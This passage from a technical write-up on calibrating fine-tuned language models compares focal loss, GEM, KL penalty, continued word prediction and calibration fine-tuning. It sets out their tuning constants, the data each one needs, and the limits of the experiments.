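| Method | Lowest loss at | What it needs besides the training answers | Constant to tune | Confidence measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | 0.69 ($\gamma = 2$) | Nothing | $\gamma$ | Class probabilities in classifiers |
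| GEM | 0.82 ($\beta = 0.7$) | Nothing | $\beta$ | None, only entropy |
| KL penalty | 0.90 if the base model is calibrated | A frozen copy of the base model | $\lambda$ | None, only accuracy |
| Continued word prediction | 0.90 | A second training task | $\lambda$ | Class probabilities in classifiers |
| CFT | 0.90 | Correct answers to questions like those in use | None in the loss | Probabilities of option letters |

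Focal loss and GEM work with any SFT data, but the right constant depends on how much the model overfits. A poor choice can leave the model worse calibrated than log loss would, as happened on the film reviews. To check the choice, a developer needs questions with known answers and a new training run for each value. A developer who has such questions can instead fit a temperature to the finished model in minutes, or use the questions for CFT.

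None of these experiments measured stated confidence or grouped repeated samples by meaning. CFT trains a model to pick a letter, which may do little to calibrate its confidence in answers it writes in full. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) extends calibration tests to free-form trivia answers from preference-tuned models like those Xiao and colleagues recalibrated. It uses a version of ECE designed for such answers.
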